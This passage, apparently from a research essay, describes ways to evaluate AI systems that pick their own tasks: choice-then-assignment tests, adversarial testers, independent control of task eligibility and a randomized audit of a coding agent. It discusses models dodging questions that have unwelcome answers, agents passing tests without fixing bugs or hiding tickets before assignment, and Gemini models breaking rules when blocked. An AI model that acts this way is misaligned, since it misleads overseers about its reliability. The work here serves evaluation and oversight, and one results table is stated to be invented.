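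More able participants chose the harder question more often. *Estimating the Model in the Paper*, a worked example using the same data, estimates the strength of this link at 0.69, with a 95% interval from 0.57 to 0.83. At that strength, if someone of average ability would pick the harder question half the time, someone one standard deviation more able would pick it about three quarters of the time.

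These participants chose after answering, so their choices could reflect how the attempts had gone. To find out what someone would have skipped, an evaluator has to ask for the choice first, as was done with the chemistry students described earlier. In *An empirical analysis of choice effects in examinee-selected items*, Liu and Wang used this order with 513 students aged about 14. The students looked at seven pairs of mathematics questions, said which question they preferred in each pair and why, and then answered both.

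Liu and Wang then treated the answers to the unchosen questions as missing and tried to recover the full results. Statistical models that accounted for the effect of choice came closer than standard ones. They could check this only because they had the complete set of answers.

A language model is easier to test this way than a student, because evaluators can ask it to choose in one conversation and assign the tasks in others. The procedure would be as follows:

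1. Show the model two tasks and ask it to pick one. Repeat with the order reversed.
2. Assign each task in a new conversation that doesn't mention the choice.
3. Have someone grade both results without knowing which task the model picked.
4. Subtract the failure rate on chosen tasks from the failure rate on declined tasks.

With $N$ pairs, and with $F$ equal to 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, the gap is

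$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(F_i^{\text{declined}}-F_i^{\text{chosen}}\right).$$

A positive gap means that the model's record on chosen tasks makes it look better than it is. The gap doesn't show why, because the declined tasks may be harder. Comparing chosen and declined tasks of the same kind is more informative about the reason.

Wang and colleagues found that models tend to avoid questions with unwelcome answers. In a hypothetical test, evaluators let a model choose one question from each of 500 pairs, where one question has an unwelcome answer and the other is ordinary. They then assign it all 500 questions with unwelcome answers. The results below are invented.

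| Unwelcome questions | Number | Dishonest answers | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the model | 72 | 4 | 5.6% |
| Declined by the model | 428 | 86 | 20.1% |
| All | 500 | 90 | 18.0% |

An overseer who saw only the chosen questions would estimate a dishonesty rate of about 6%, a third of the true rate. The rate is 14.5 percentage points higher on declined questions than on chosen ones, with a standard error of about 3.3 points. If both rates were around 6%, the model would be declining questions for some reason other than dishonesty, which would count against Wang and colleagues' interpretation of the avoidance as covert sycophancy.

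Evaluators could adapt the experiments of Wang and colleagues and of Kumar and colleagues by also assigning the task the model declined. Kumar and colleagues let the model decline both tasks. They read the choice from the probabilities the model assigns to the letters A and B, so they can measure how strong a preference is without running the same choice many times.

Nahum and colleagues found a hint that the gap might be positive. On a scale of 0 to 100, the models rated their motivation 12 points higher for tasks they chose than for tasks they didn't. In separate runs, ratings made before a task correlated with the quality of the work at 0.33 on average. But the ratings varied greatly between kinds of task, and some kinds may simply be easier to do well.

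The main drawback is that the model must do two tasks for every choice. A model may also choose differently if it learns that it will have to do both tasks anyway. Evaluators could reduce this problem by letting the choice take effect in a random half of the pairs, though they would then learn nothing about the declined tasks in that half.

### A separate tester that searches for failures

When tasks are drawn at random, most of the testing effort goes to ordinary ones. A separate tester, either a person or a program, searches for failures directly. It proposes a task, lets the system attempt it, and compares the score with the best known result. It then creates variations of the tasks with the largest gap between the two, called regret. The tester should have a reference solution for each task so that it doesn't fill the test with impossible ones, as an unfiltered proposer can in self-play.

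If the search raises the share of distinguishing tasks from 1% to 10%, a tester needs about 30 tasks, instead of 300 random ones, for a 95% chance of including at least one that distinguishes. But the minimax regret theorems assume a teacher that finds the tasks with the highest regret, and a real tester may not find them.

OpenAI reports using several methods of this kind. One, called LASER, combines simple statistical classifiers with reasoning models to find data especially valuable for safety evaluation. In another, language models look for past conversations in which the user's mood got worse, then consider whether ChatGPT caused this. Such conversations were roughly twice as likely to contain problems.

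Searching for unhappy users would find many kinds of bad behaviour but tend to miss flattery. A chatbot that seeks approval may tell people that their bad business plans are excellent, and they are unlikely to be unhappy until much later. A tester built from the same model as the system could have a similar problem if it fails to recognise the system's mistakes.

Assigning tasks by lottery can help estimate what share of failures a tester misses. If the lottery turns up ten failures, and six are of kinds the tester had already found, the tester probably catches around 60% of the failures that occur in practice. With only ten cases, the true figure could be anywhere from about 26% to 88%.

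Failures found by searching are also weak evidence of how often a system fails. The prompts that had caused trouble before predicted change poorly, perhaps because they were not a representative sample of use. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling conversations where trouble is likely and then correcting for it. As with propensity weighting, every conversation would need a known, nonzero chance of being selected.

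### Independent control over which tasks count

Every design so far can fail if someone with an interest in the result controls which tasks it includes. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, encountered a version of this problem while studying people.

In August 2025, METR began an experiment on whether AI tools help experienced programmers work faster. The 57 participants submitted tasks they planned to do, and a lottery decided whether they could use AI for each one. But between 30% and 50% of the programmers told METR they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks he or she had to do without AI.

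Among programmers who had taken part in an earlier study, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI. The random assignment was fair, but it covered only the tasks that people submitted. METR believes the true benefit was probably larger, because the missing tasks were ones where people expected AI to help most.

An agent could cause the same problem if it writes its own tickets, closes old ones or marks them as blocked before the lottery. If this removes half of the distinguishing tasks, the chance that none of the 300 assigned tasks is a distinguishing one rises from 5% to about 22%.

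Someone who gains nothing from a high score should decide which tasks are eligible. They should set the rules in advance, receive every task before the system can alter it, list the tasks they exclude, and keep the test tasks away from the people who train the system.

OpenAI's replay study shows why the list of exclusions matters. For its ChatGPT forecasts, the company left out business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with file attachments, partly for privacy and technical reasons. The study therefore could not detect failures that occur only in those conversations. The company also wrote the graders and had an interest in the results. But it finalized its main predictions for GPT-5.4 before seeing the figures from real use, although the method included a change made after that model's release.

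Outside evaluators can avoid some of this dependence by using public data. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) argue in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that governments and independent researchers need ways to test models under realistic conditions. In the replay study, samples from WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time. The estimated rates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Using public data therefore reduces accuracy, but nobody at the company has to approve the tasks.

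Independent admission takes time, and the outside party may know too little about the work to judge which exclusions are reasonable. The outside party also has to be independent in practice, and an evaluator that expects to lose its contract after a bad result benefits from a good score.

METR randomized whether people could use AI, Williams and colleagues replayed old conversations, and Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues assigned scenarios they had written. None of these evaluations randomly assigned part of an AI system's live work, so they don't show how well doing so would work in practice.

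### A design for one coding agent

Suppose a company's coding agent picks bug reports from a backlog that receives 6,000 a year. The company worries that the agent has learned to make the existing tests pass instead of fixing the reported problem. When the tests cover the bug, both goals lead to the same fix. The company can distinguish the two goals only on reports where the tests can pass with the bug still present. Suppose these are 1% of the total.

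A program copies each report into a log before the agent can label it, close it or mark it as blocked. A team that isn't responsible for the agent's success rate controls the log and records every excluded report, such as one that would require access to customer data.

A lottery assigns 5% of the reports. The agent picks its other work in one session and does all its work in new sessions, which present every report in the same format. As long as no notes carry over between sessions, the agent can't easily tell while working whether it chose the report or the lottery assigned it. The agent works on a copy of the code, and a maintainer reviews each change before it goes live. A reviewer also uses the bug report to write a new test that the agent never sees. If this takes half an hour per report, the 300 reports require about 150 hours a year.

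The company also draws 200 pairs of old reports whose correct fixes are already on file. It asks the agent to choose one report from each pair, then assigns it both. If the agent tends to decline reports with poor tests and also fixes a smaller share of them, its ordinary record makes it look better than it is.

The lottery should produce about three distinguishing reports. If the agent leaves the bug in place in two of them, the company has a good reason to investigate, but the failure rate could still be anywhere from about 9% to 99%. A separate tester can then take 40 old bugs and prepare two versions of each, one with a visible test that catches the bug and one without. Both versions include clear steps for reproducing the problem. If the agent fixes 38 bugs with the visible test and only 15 without it, a general lack of coding skill is unlikely to explain the difference.

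A smaller fixed set of tests covers situations that are too risky to wait for in live work, such as a job the agent can't finish without breaking a rule. The company reruns these tests after every update, with and without an approved way for the agent to report the obstacle. In a follow-up by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, two Gemini models took the rule-breaking shortcut in 13 of 18 blocked runs without a way to report the problem, and in 4 of 18 with one.

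If reviewers find no failures in the 300 assigned reports, the company can be about 95% confident that the agent fails on fewer than 1% of eligible reports in ways the reviewers would notice. The agent could still have a wrong goal that affects one report in a thousand, or about six a year.
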